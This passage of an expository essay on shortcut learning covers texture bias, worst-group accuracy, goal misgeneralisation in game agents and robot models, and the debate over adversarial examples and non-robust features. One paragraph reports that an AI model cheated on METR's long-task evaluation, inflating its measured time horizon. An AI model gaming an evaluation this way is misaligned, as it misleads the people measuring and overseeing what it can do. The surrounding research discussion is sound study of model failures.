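The background is a further problem, because in the original images the texture covers the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that keeps the texture only on the object. This change raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did in the standard test. A network could therefore score higher in the standard test by disregarding the background, without processing shape any better.

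Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided conflicts between features. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much performance dropped. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on *local* shape, such as small contours, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture.

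Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from pictures that isolate shape or texture. For each cue, they score a model by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right label among all its guesses. On this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, or practically none, compared with 0.77 in the old test. Six larger models from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, trained on very large image collections, all preferred shape. The new test is a better measure of how well a model can use each cue by itself, but the old one, despite its faults, came closer to measuring which cue a model relies on when the two disagree.

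Texture bias also still appears in conflict tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still mostly followed texture, while networks whose training also used language shifted towards shape. The original finding that networks and people answer differently on these images seems secure, but the stronger claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture does not.

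It is also debatable whether texture counts as a shortcut here. Elephant skin is part of an elephant and a good sign of one, unlike the grass in a picture of a cow. When both cues are legitimate, it makes sense to ask whether the model gives each the right weight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests this in models that take both images and text. The experimenters gave a model an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly about the same quantity, and inferred from its answer how much weight it gave the image. They then used the model's errors with each cue alone to calculate the weight that an ideal observer would give the image. The ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 and the actual ones from 0.01 to 0.49, and the models that read the image least accurately fell furthest below the ideal. In another experiment, the image conflicted with the colour that language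 would suggest for an object, and answers followed the image on 64% to 79% of clean pictures. A model's reliance on a cue can thus depend heavily on what the cue competes with.

### Averages and worst groups

Cue-conflict cases are often rare, so errors on them barely lower average accuracy. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set in 2019 by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, to test training methods aimed at the worst group. In training, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. On pictures in the same proportions, a classifier that got every water bird on land wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy of 98.8%.

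Sagawa and colleagues divided the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. A standard network classified 97.3% of pictures correctly on average, weighted by how common each group was in training, but only 60.0% in its worst group, a gap that the average alone would not reveal.

When there are many small groups, the worst group's accuracy can be low just by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and testers have 20 pictures per group. The chance that at least one group shows an accuracy of 75% or lower is almost 60%. Before drawing conclusions from the worst group, testers should collect new pictures for it and measure again.

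### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent can learn a shortcut instead of the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent cleared the obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The agent missed the coin less often when even a few per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place.

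The game also shows why testers should not count successes alone. An agent that only runs right will still pick up the coin sometimes, when it happens to lie on the way. Testers can tell the two goals apart by measuring how often the agent reaches the right-hand end without the coin.

Recent robot models fail in much the same way. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the part of LIBERO about picking up objects. The scene was the same as in training, but the instruction named a different object that the robot could see and reach. The last two columns of the table give the share of trials in which the robot made a definite attempt at each object.

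| Model | Success with the usual instruction | Went for the newly named object | Went for the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 1.8% | 96.3% |

Physical robots did no better. A robot controlled by π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and for the usual one in 80.8%. With GR00T, the figures were 4.2% and 94.2%. The wording of the instruction rarely affected which object the robot moved towards, but it did affect how well the robot moved. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the usual task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%.

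The robots may have fallen back on what they knew because they lacked the skill to handle the other object in that position. In a control, Fang and colleagues gave three models new instructions in familiar scenes, then repeated the test with the usual object taken away. On average, contact with the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of trials, and success at the task doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. The usual object had therefore been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. But a success rate of 40% is still low, so lack of skill explains part of the failure too.

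Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use the cleanest design. They train a model on two tasks, each paired with its own irrelevant visual cue, such as a particular camera angle. At test time they swap the cues, so the instruction for task A comes with the cue for task B. For each swapped trial, they record separately whether the robot completed the instructed task and whether it attempted the task paired with that cue in training.

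With the largest difference in camera angle, the model π0 completed the instructed task in 0% of crossed trials and a smaller model, SmolVLA, in 10%. These success rates are similar, but the models failed for different reasons, which an engineer would have to treat differently. π0 attempted the other task in 99% of trials because it had learned to choose its task by the camera angle. SmolVLA never attempted the other task, so its failures must have some other cause, perhaps that the unfamiliar combination disrupted its movements.

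Both models had learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine which one used the shortcut. The strength of the cue also mattered. On a physical robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired each task with a particular cup colour, and a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When they trained it with a background towel as an extra cue for one task, it followed the cues in every trial.

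### Right answers from language and reasoning models

It is harder to say what the shortcut would be in a puzzle, which has no background such as grass. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked models for their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that were wrong, those that expressed the intended concept, and those that fitted the examples in some unintended way.

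When the models received the grids as text, the best ones, including OpenAI's o3, got about as many answers right as people did, but their rules expressed the intended concept much less often than people's did. In text each colour is a digit, so a rule like "keep the shape with the highest digit" might fit every example while using a property that doesn't exist in the picture. When the models received the grids as images, they got far fewer answers right, yet a substantial share of their rules did express the intended concept. They often stated a rule correctly but failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how often the models found the intended concept when they worked from text, and understates it when they worked from images.

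The method depends on the model having applied the rule it states. However, a model may produce an answer in one way and then plausibly describe another. Stated rules are better evidence than answers alone, but they are also outputs and do not prove which rule the model applied.

A different strategy is to give the model a new task that should be easy for anything that has the concept. Keyon Vafa and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted their next positions very accurately. The researchers wanted to know if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which two bodies attract each other with the force

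F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the network a little further, so that it would output forces instead of positions, and then had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a complicated expression with no physical meaning. With a different sample of solar systems, it found a different one.

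This is good evidence that the network did not have Newton's law in a form it could easily reuse. The network may still have succeeded at its task. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that only continues ellipses would also have a low loss. Continuing ellipses may be good enough for predicting positions, but it is a shortcut if the designers want a model of mechanics that also works for forces.

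When agents carry out long tasks, the program that scores the result can provide the shortcut. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, met this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. A success rate that mixes honest solutions with cheating doesn't measure how much work the model would get done.

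### How much a passed test proves

Suppose that a cow detector passes a test with 300 independent pictures of cows off grass and makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate on such pictures is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test cases, the testers can put its failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the model would have made at least one mistake in the test more than 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n cases without a mistake is 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

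The test cases must be independent. Three hundred pictures of the same ten cows on one beach may provide little more evidence than ten independent pictures, which would raise the limit on the error rate to about 26%. The cases must also be a random sample of the conflicts that matter, since success on beaches can't be used to set a limit for snow. The result applies only to the copy of the model tested, and because training is underspecified, a copy retrained with another random seed must be tested again.

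Even a perfect sample limits the failure rate only for the shortcut being tested. The detector might pass because it uses the fence posts and feeding troughs that happened to appear in all 300 pictures. The testers can build another test for fences, but they can never list every possible shortcut. Holding out whole data sets can catch some shortcuts that nobody has named, provided that they differ between the data sets.

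People also tend to list features they can see. Adversarial examples suggest that networks respond to some features that no one looking at the pictures would think to list.

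## The experiment that trained classifiers on non-robust features

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. An approximate search succeeded for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

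Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly legible, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also *transfer*, meaning that those made to fool one network often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. When they made adversarial changes for one network and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, the other network mislabelled 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, it mislabelled only 5.9%.

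Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely improbable inputs, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every picture. This doesn't explain why networks trained on different data should have pockets in the same places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so with ε = 0.01 and every weight of size 0.1, the sum rises by about 3.1. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.06.

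This idea led to a fast attack. The attacker computes whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases it. On MNIST, the attack fooled one network on 89.4% of digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On this account, adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

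Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the sensitivity comes from features that predict the label, including on new pictures, whereas both earlier explanations treat it as a fault in the model.

### Useful features and robust features

The definitions cover two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each feature is a number f(x), shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let Δ be the set of changes an attacker may make.

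- A feature is *useful* if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that on average it points towards the right label.
- It is *robustly useful* if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all changes δ in Δ. It still points towards the right label after the attacker has made the worst change to each input.
- It is a *useful non-robust feature* if it is useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but is not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

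A classifier in this framework gives each feature a weight w_f, adds up the weighted features and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[y·(b + Σ w_f f(x))].

If the two classes are equally common, this equals −Σ w_f E[y·f(x)]. Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)], and the loss doesn't include the attacker's change δ. When the sum of the squared weights has a fixed limit, the loss is lowest if each weight is proportional to the feature's usefulness. Equally useful robust and non-robust features therefore get equal weight, whether or not people can see them. The loss can favour the robust feature only if it includes the attacker's changes, as it does in adversarial training.

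### Ten thousand weak features

An example based on *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a model can gain from features that are almost worthless individually. One robust feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each follow a normal distribution with mean 0.02y and variance 1. All the features are independent given the label. Any one of the weak features alone would predict the label correctly 50.8% of the time.

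Their average predicts the label much better. It also has mean 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right answer in 97.7% of cases. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.04 against the label, one twenty-fifth of that feature's standard deviation, the mean of the average becomes −0.02y and the answer is right in only 2.3% of cases. The same shift cannot change the sign of the robust feature.

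The best predictor adds the log-odds from the average a and the robust feature. The average contributes 400a, which is typically 8 in favour of the right label, and the robust feature contributes ln 19, or about 2.9, in favour of the label it indicates.

| Classifier using | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
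| Both, in the best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |

So a tiny shift is enough to make the best predictor on the training distribution fail. Better training would not help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the robust feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with an error rate of at most d has an accuracy of at most 19d against shifts of this relative size. A classifier that is 99% accurate without these shifts is therefore at most 19% accurate against them, however much data it was trained on.

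The theorem depends on a distribution in which no feature is both robust and nearly perfect. Photographs may be different, since people can recognise most objects in them despite tiny changes. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data to find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features.

### Filtering a training set through a network

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, in which they grouped some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes. For CIFAR-10, they limited the attacker's changes to each image to a total length of 0.5, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads a change of that length evenly, each of the image's 3,072 values moves by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

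They built a *robustified* training set to keep only the features that a robust network uses:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Take a training picture x and record its representation in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training picture at random, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until its representation is close to that of x.
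4. Store the result with the label of x.

Because the starting picture is chosen at random, any feature that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in that picture and have no connection with the label of x. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a *non-robust* set by the same steps, using the representation of an ordinary network. The pictures in that set tend to look like the random starting picture instead of x.

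| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. The training method therefore cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability, because its result depends on the features in the data. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, did not lower the 48% accuracy much. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so it had not simply recovered the old network's weights from the pictures. It is still much less robust than the adversarially trained network, partly because Ilyas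 and colleagues tested it on real pictures, which differ from the filtered ones it was trained on. Its accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.5% on filtered test pictures.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The robustified set shows what happens when useful non-robust features are largely missing. The more surprising experiment leaves them as the only features that point to the right answer:

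1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose a target class.
3. Make a small adversarial change, within the same limit of 0.5, that leads the network to answer with the target class.
4. Store the altered picture with the *target* as its label.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on original test pictures with their correct labels.

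In the *random-target* set, each picture has a randomly chosen target. In the *fixed-target* set, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". To a person, both sets look like the original photographs with the wrong labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
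| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline is less simple for Restricted ImageNet because 118 of its 203 original ImageNet categories are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score about 58% if every category had equally many test pictures. But the altered training sets would not teach a network to do this, since most of the dogs in them carry another label.

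The 10,000 weak features help explain how a model can learn anything from such data. If we take a case whose true label is −1, shift each weak feature up by 0.04 and relabel the case +1, the weak features now have mean +0.02, just as in a genuine +1 case. A model that learns to rely on them has learned something true about unaltered cases, even though the robust feature in the altered case still indicates −1.

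With random targets, the robust feature is unrelated to the new labels, so the best predictor ignores it and classifies 97.7% of the original cases correctly. With fixed targets, the robust feature indicates the *wrong* label 95% of the time during training, so the best predictor learns to use it in reverse. On the original cases, the reversed feature usually counts against the correct label, and accuracy falls to 90.2%, compared with 99.2% for the best predictor trained on the original data. Real networks lost much more accuracy, but they also lost more with fixed targets than with random ones.

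The fixed-target experiment is also a cue-conflict test. A network trained on the fixed-target set has seen cat shapes only with the label "deer", so in an unaltered test picture of a cat, the shape indicates "deer" while the non-robust features indicate "cat". On CIFAR-10, the network gave 43.7% of test pictures their true label and 16.2% the label paired with their shape in training. About 40% of its answers matched neither.

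Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with adversarial changes made against a robust network. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so these changes should carry little information about the target. The new network gave the true label to only 5.8% of pictures and the label paired with the shape to 65.5%. This control makes it hard to attribute the 43.7% to a quirk of training on altered pictures.

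Random targets provide weaker evidence than fixed ones. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using a visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels have no link with the feature at first, but moving it by 0.1 towards each target creates a weak link, from which a network could learn to recognise cats by their visible features. With fixed targets, a dog labelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, so the visible feature still indicates the wrong label and cannot explain a correct answer.

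The fixed-target result also addresses a gap in the definitions. Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as a useful non-robust feature. If the attack had flipped only the useless part of such mixtures, the network would have learned the wrong labels from the useful part.

The random-target set is effectively a partial-input baseline, with the visible features made uninformative instead of removed. It therefore cannot measure how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features. The fixed-target set comes closer to measuring this, because the network could use both kinds of feature and mostly used the non-robust ones. But the adversarial changes may have made those features stronger than they are in real photographs, so a network trained on unaltered photographs might rely on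 them less. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that *some* adversarial examples come from useful features, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) collects replies from other researchers, some of whom propose different explanations.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses these features will fool both. In the example with 10,000 features, every good classifier gives the weak features positive weight, so a single shift fools them all.

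Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on five architectures. They trained a network of each type on the fixed-target set, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a network of each type trained on the original data. These examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target set. One would expect this if both measurements depend on how many non-robust features an architecture shares with ResNet-50. However, five architectures are few, and the result is also compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that models learn similar weights, although that explanation leaves out why those weights are useful.

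### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues worked out exactly where the vulnerability comes from when two classes have normal distributions. The classes have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data vary in each direction. The best classifier classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so it gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less.

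Suppose a classifier uses two independent features, a wide one with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and a narrow one with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, where the sign depends on the class. The wide feature alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, and the narrow one 97.7%. Dividing each feature's mean by its variance gives weights of 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40. A typical positive case then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker could bring that score to zero by lowering the wide feature by 5 or the narrow one by 0.125.

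Whether 0.125 is a small change depends on the measure. It is 2.5 standard deviations of the narrow feature, which is large relative to the data's spread, but an attacker's limit applies to the length of the change, regardless of direction. By the main theorem, the extra loss an attacker can cause, when longer changes carry a higher penalty, depends on the mismatch between these two measures. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two measures then differ only by a constant factor.

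The theorem assumes no fault in the classifier, since it concerns a model that has learned the true means and covariance. The data determine one measure, and people determine the other when they decide which changes should make no difference. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They also show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' example. In another artificial data set, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but minimising any standard loss produces one that is accurate and fragile.

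### Medical images

Whether a network uses the same features as radiologists do in medical images matters more than whether it uses the same features as people do in photos of cats. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical data sets, including X-rays, ultrasound images and tissue slides. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

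Networks trained only on the altered, apparently mislabelled images scored well above chance on all five original test sets. Balanced accuracy was 59.2% on PathMNIST (tissue images), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not report a fixed-target version, so some of this accuracy might come from visible features that leaked into the changes.

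They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. The second pair of columns in the table is for test images that the researchers had degraded, for example by blurring them, adding noise or changing the contrast. OctMNIST consists of scans of the retina.

| Data set | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Ordinary training, degraded images | Adversarial training, degraded images |
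|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A hospital that chose between these networks by held-out accuracy would choose the ordinary one, which does worse on degraded images. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best result on degraded images. Under direct attack, the ordinary networks' accuracy was almost zero on every data set, while the adversarially trained networks' accuracy was between 57% and 74%.

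Buckner's discussion of "grue" left open whether features foreign to people are projectible, and these numbers help answer that question. Non-robust features evidently carry over to new images from the same source. They seem to carry over less well when the images change, but adversarial training alters more about a network than its reliance on these features, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. The images were also only 32 pixels wide and were degraded artificially, so images from another manufacturer's scanner would be a better test.

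### What explanations can show

Designers often try to find out what a network relies on by generating an explanation of its output, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it most. Mouton and colleagues compare two such maps for a scan of a right kidney. In the map for an adversarially trained network, the influential pixels lie mainly on the relevant anatomy. The map for an ordinary network looks almost like noise, and a tiny change to the scan rearranges it.

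Smoothing the second map could make it look like a kidney, but Ilyas and colleagues object that methods of this kind hide features the network uses. They infer that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A faithful explanation has to include everything the answer depends on, even features that mean nothing to people.

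The inference assumes that non-robust features are always unintelligible. Ilyas and colleagues call them "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but this doesn't follow from their definition, which concerns only how a feature behaves under small changes. Suppose one hospital treats most of the cancer patients, and its scanner makes every image 1% brighter. Brightness would then predict cancer, and a change too small to see would reverse the prediction. Yet anyone can understand the explanation that the network relies on overall brightness, and a technician can check it with a few lines of code.

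It also assumes that an explanation must go feature by feature. None of the 10,000 weak features means much alone, but we can describe the whole rule accurately in one sentence by saying that the classifier averages them and answers with the sign. A person who understood that rule still couldn't apply it by eye, and perhaps Ilyas and colleagues have in mind the kind of understanding that would let a person do so. A doctor who must decide at the bedside whether to trust a diagnosis may well need that kind. An engineer who has to approve the network needs less, provided that somebody can identify and measure the features it uses.

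## Whether adversarial examples exploit real features or faults in the model

The fixed-target experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry information about the labels of ordinary pictures, but it doesn't show how many do. Suppose a cow detector gives a large weight to a pattern of pixels that appeared with cows in its training pictures only by chance. The pattern is nearly absent from new pictures, so the weight does little harm until an attacker adds a trace of the pattern and changes the answer. This is a fault in the model, and better training could remove it. If the attack instead works by reversing a pattern that really distinguishes cows from other things, the model has learned what the loss rewarded, and more training of the same kind won't help.

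In 2019 the online journal Distill published an exchange about whether adversarial examples exploit real features or faults in the model. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to deny that faults can cause adversarial examples. They claim that repairing the faults would not be enough, because useful features would still leave a model vulnerable.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that exploit only faults. An ordinary attack on a network f changes a picture x step by step to lower f's loss for the target label. Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ … f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights, and changed the picture to lower

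L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label).

The altered picture therefore has to fool f while the other ten networks still classify it correctly. Reversing a useful feature that all the networks share would fool the others too, so the attack has to exploit something specific to f.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two ways of limiting the change, by its total length and by the largest change to any pixel value. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment, training a new network on the altered pictures and testing it on unaltered ones.

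| Limit and attack | Fools the attacked network | Gives another network the same wrong answer | New network gives the true label | New network gives the label paired with the visible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Largest change, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Largest change, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

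Nakkiran's examples fool the attacked network almost every time, but they rarely transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about real pictures. The same network can therefore be attacked through real features or through its own faults, depending on the attacker's method. Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say it supports their view, because the examples that no longer transferred were also no longer useful for training. Nakkiran also had to add a term to the attack's objective to keep useful features out, whereas ordinary attacks exploit them by default.

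The third row fits their view less well. In the original fixed-target result, the new network followed the non-robust features more often than the visible object, and they cite this as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features. But when the attack limited the largest change, Nakkiran's new network followed the visible object more often. The preference evidently depends on the attack method.

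Nakkiran also shows that training can create a fault when the data contain no fragile pattern. In the example, each picture is plain black or plain white, with pixel values within 0.1 of −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A rule based on average brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but it became fragile as further training lowered the loss, because fitting the mislabelled pictures requires its answer to change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

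Another objection is that Ilyas and colleagues' paper defines non-robust features so broadly that every data set contains them. Nakkiran points out that for any robust feature, there is a fragile function with exactly the same values on all the data. For example, one could add to average brightness a term that is zero on every picture in the distribution but changes sharply between them. We therefore learn nothing about a data set from the fact that it contains non-robust features. This objection does not apply to the experiments, because a network learned something from the altered pictures that carried over to real ones.

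The fixed-target result also implies that checking training data by eye can fail to reveal an attack. Suppose an attacker changes every picture imperceptibly towards the next class in the list but leaves the *correct* label on it, so that an inspector would find nothing wrong with the pictures or the labels. A network trained on this set will tend to link each label with the next class's non-robust features. Nakkiran infers from the published accuracy that it would give unaltered pictures the previous class's label 43.7% of the time, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

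### Leaks from visible features

One weakness of the random-target experiment is that visible features can leak into the altered pictures. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated how much a model can learn from this leak alone. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, each a weighted sum of pixels that provably resists small changes. A new linear classifier, trained on the random-target set using only these features, labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

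Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the random-target network reached 63.3%. The leak could account for about a quarter of the network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound, because more complicated robust features might leak more. On the fixed-target set the same ten features gave an accuracy of 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh found no leak there and considers it plausible that non-robust features produced most of that network's accuracy.

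Another reply in the exchange questions the focus on tiny changes and treats adversarial examples as just the worst case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later meets. Networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes using only the finest detail in each photograph, which looks plain grey to a person. Protecting a model against tiny changes can also make it more vulnerable to other changes. Adversarial training, for example, lowered accuracy on artificially foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agree that tiny changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They add that their experiments undermine most researchers' earlier assumption that sensitivity to noise came from flaws that better models would not have.

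### Features that only classifiers find useful

If a pattern is a real feature of cats, it might be expected to help other methods of learning from images too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using three methods that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

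Li and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers to make a non-robust and a robust version of CIFAR-10. They then trained networks on each version using ordinary supervised training and three other methods. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict the class from the network's representation, and divided this by the accuracy for networks trained on the original pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples made for networks trained with one method also rarely fooled networks trained with another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

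The result shows that these features are narrow, but not that they are unreal. A network that fills in missing patches gains almost nothing from a pattern too faint to affect how the picture looks, even if that pattern predicts the class perfectly. By the same test, a faint shadow that reliably indicates a tumour might not count as a real feature either. Li and colleagues also took the features from supervised classifiers, which gave supervised learning an advantage in the test. Still, concepts are valuable partly because they serve many tasks, and a pattern that helps only with labelling lacks that value.

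### Too many features in too little space

The features might be real, and the fault might lie in how the network stores them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) develop this idea from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network often represents a feature as a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it causes each active feature to slightly activate the features it overlaps with.

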